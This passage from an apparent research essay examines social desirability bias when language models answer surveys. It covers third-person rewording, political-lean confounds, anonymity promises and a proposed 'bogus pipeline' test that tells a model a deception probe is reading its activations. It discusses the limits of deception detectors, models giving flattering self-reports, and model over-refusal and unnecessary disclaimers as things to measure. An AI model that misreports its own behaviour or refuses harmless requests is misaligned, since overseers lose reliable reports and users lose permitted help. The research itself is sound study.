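Asking people what others think can make them more candid, because they can express an unpopular view without admitting they hold it. Chapala and colleagues offer other explanations for the effect in models. The phrasing may make a prompt seem less like an evaluation, or give the model less reason to agree with the user. It may also turn role-play into prediction, as when Gui and Toubia asked a model to forecast what a customer would do. The rewording experiment can't separate these explanations, which matters more for studying the model itself than for predicting how voters will answer.

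The gap may also reflect political leaning as well as social desirability. On all nine questions, liberals chose the approved answer more often than conservatives did, frequently by a wide margin. A model with left-leaning opinions would therefore show a positive gap even if social desirability had no effect on its answers. The question about helping people with drug addiction is a cleaner test, because liberals and conservatives were only 0.18 apart on it, compared with 0.60 for income inequality. On this question, third-person phrasing reduced GPT-4.1 mini's gap from 0.30 to 0.24, a modest change that is harder to explain as a correction of political bias.

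The benefit was more consistent over time than across surveys. In GPT-4.1 mini, the neutral third-person version improved answers to the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 election surveys. The researchers then tried it on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Answers to only two, on the environment and on rule by a strong leader, improved on both measures in all three countries. Researchers who plan to use this phrasing should therefore test it on their own questions. They should also remember that human survey answers contain desirability bias too.

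### Anonymity and the threat of detection

Two older methods leave the question unchanged and try to alter what respondents believe about the consequences of their answers. In the first, researchers promise anonymity so that respondents believe an embarrassing answer can't hurt them. In the second, the bogus pipeline, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971, researchers try to convince respondents that a lie would be detected. They attach respondents to an impressive machine and claim that it can read their real attitudes. The machine does nothing, but respondents who believe the claim may admit a prejudice rather than risk being caught denying it.

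Tests of anonymity on models have been limited. Malberg and colleagues found little difference between GPT-4o's confidential and public answers, but they had no prompt that left confidentiality unmentioned, so the experiment could not show whether promising it makes a model more candid than saying nothing about it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also varies a confidentiality assurance, in an invitation to a "Citizens' Survey", but the simulated person only decides whether to take part, so the experiment measures willingness to answer rather than honesty.

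Even a large difference between confidential and public answers would not show that the confidential ones were accurate, because the promise of confidentiality can itself act as a cue, as it may have in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates.

No study appears to have tried the bogus pipeline on a language model. The obvious way to do it would be to tell the model that a probe is reading its activations and will flag any false answer. Such probes exist, which makes the claim more plausible than the one Jones and Sigall made about their machine, but the model may have learned from its training text how unreliable they are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a probe works well only if some consistent internal pattern accompanies a model's lies, which can't be assumed.

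Chapala and colleagues argue that anonymity, the bogus pipeline and randomised response all work in people by changing how easily respondents think they could be found out. Because a model learns about these arrangements only from its prompt, they count all three as rewording. That seems right for a model that answers a single questionnaire and never experiences the consequences. Matched pairs and list experiments differ because they also restrict the answers the model can give.

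A test of the bogus pipeline should measure accuracy, because a model could take the warning as a hint that the researcher wants modesty, and describe itself more modestly. One could ask a model, with and without the warning, how often it refuses harmless requests or adds unnecessary disclaimers, and compare its answers with a record of its behaviour. Another group of runs should get an equally long and alarming notice about something irrelevant. If the warning brought the answers closer to the record and the irrelevant notice did not, the method would have some value for models. If the warning only made every answer less flattering, including those that were already accurate, it would have replaced one bias with another.
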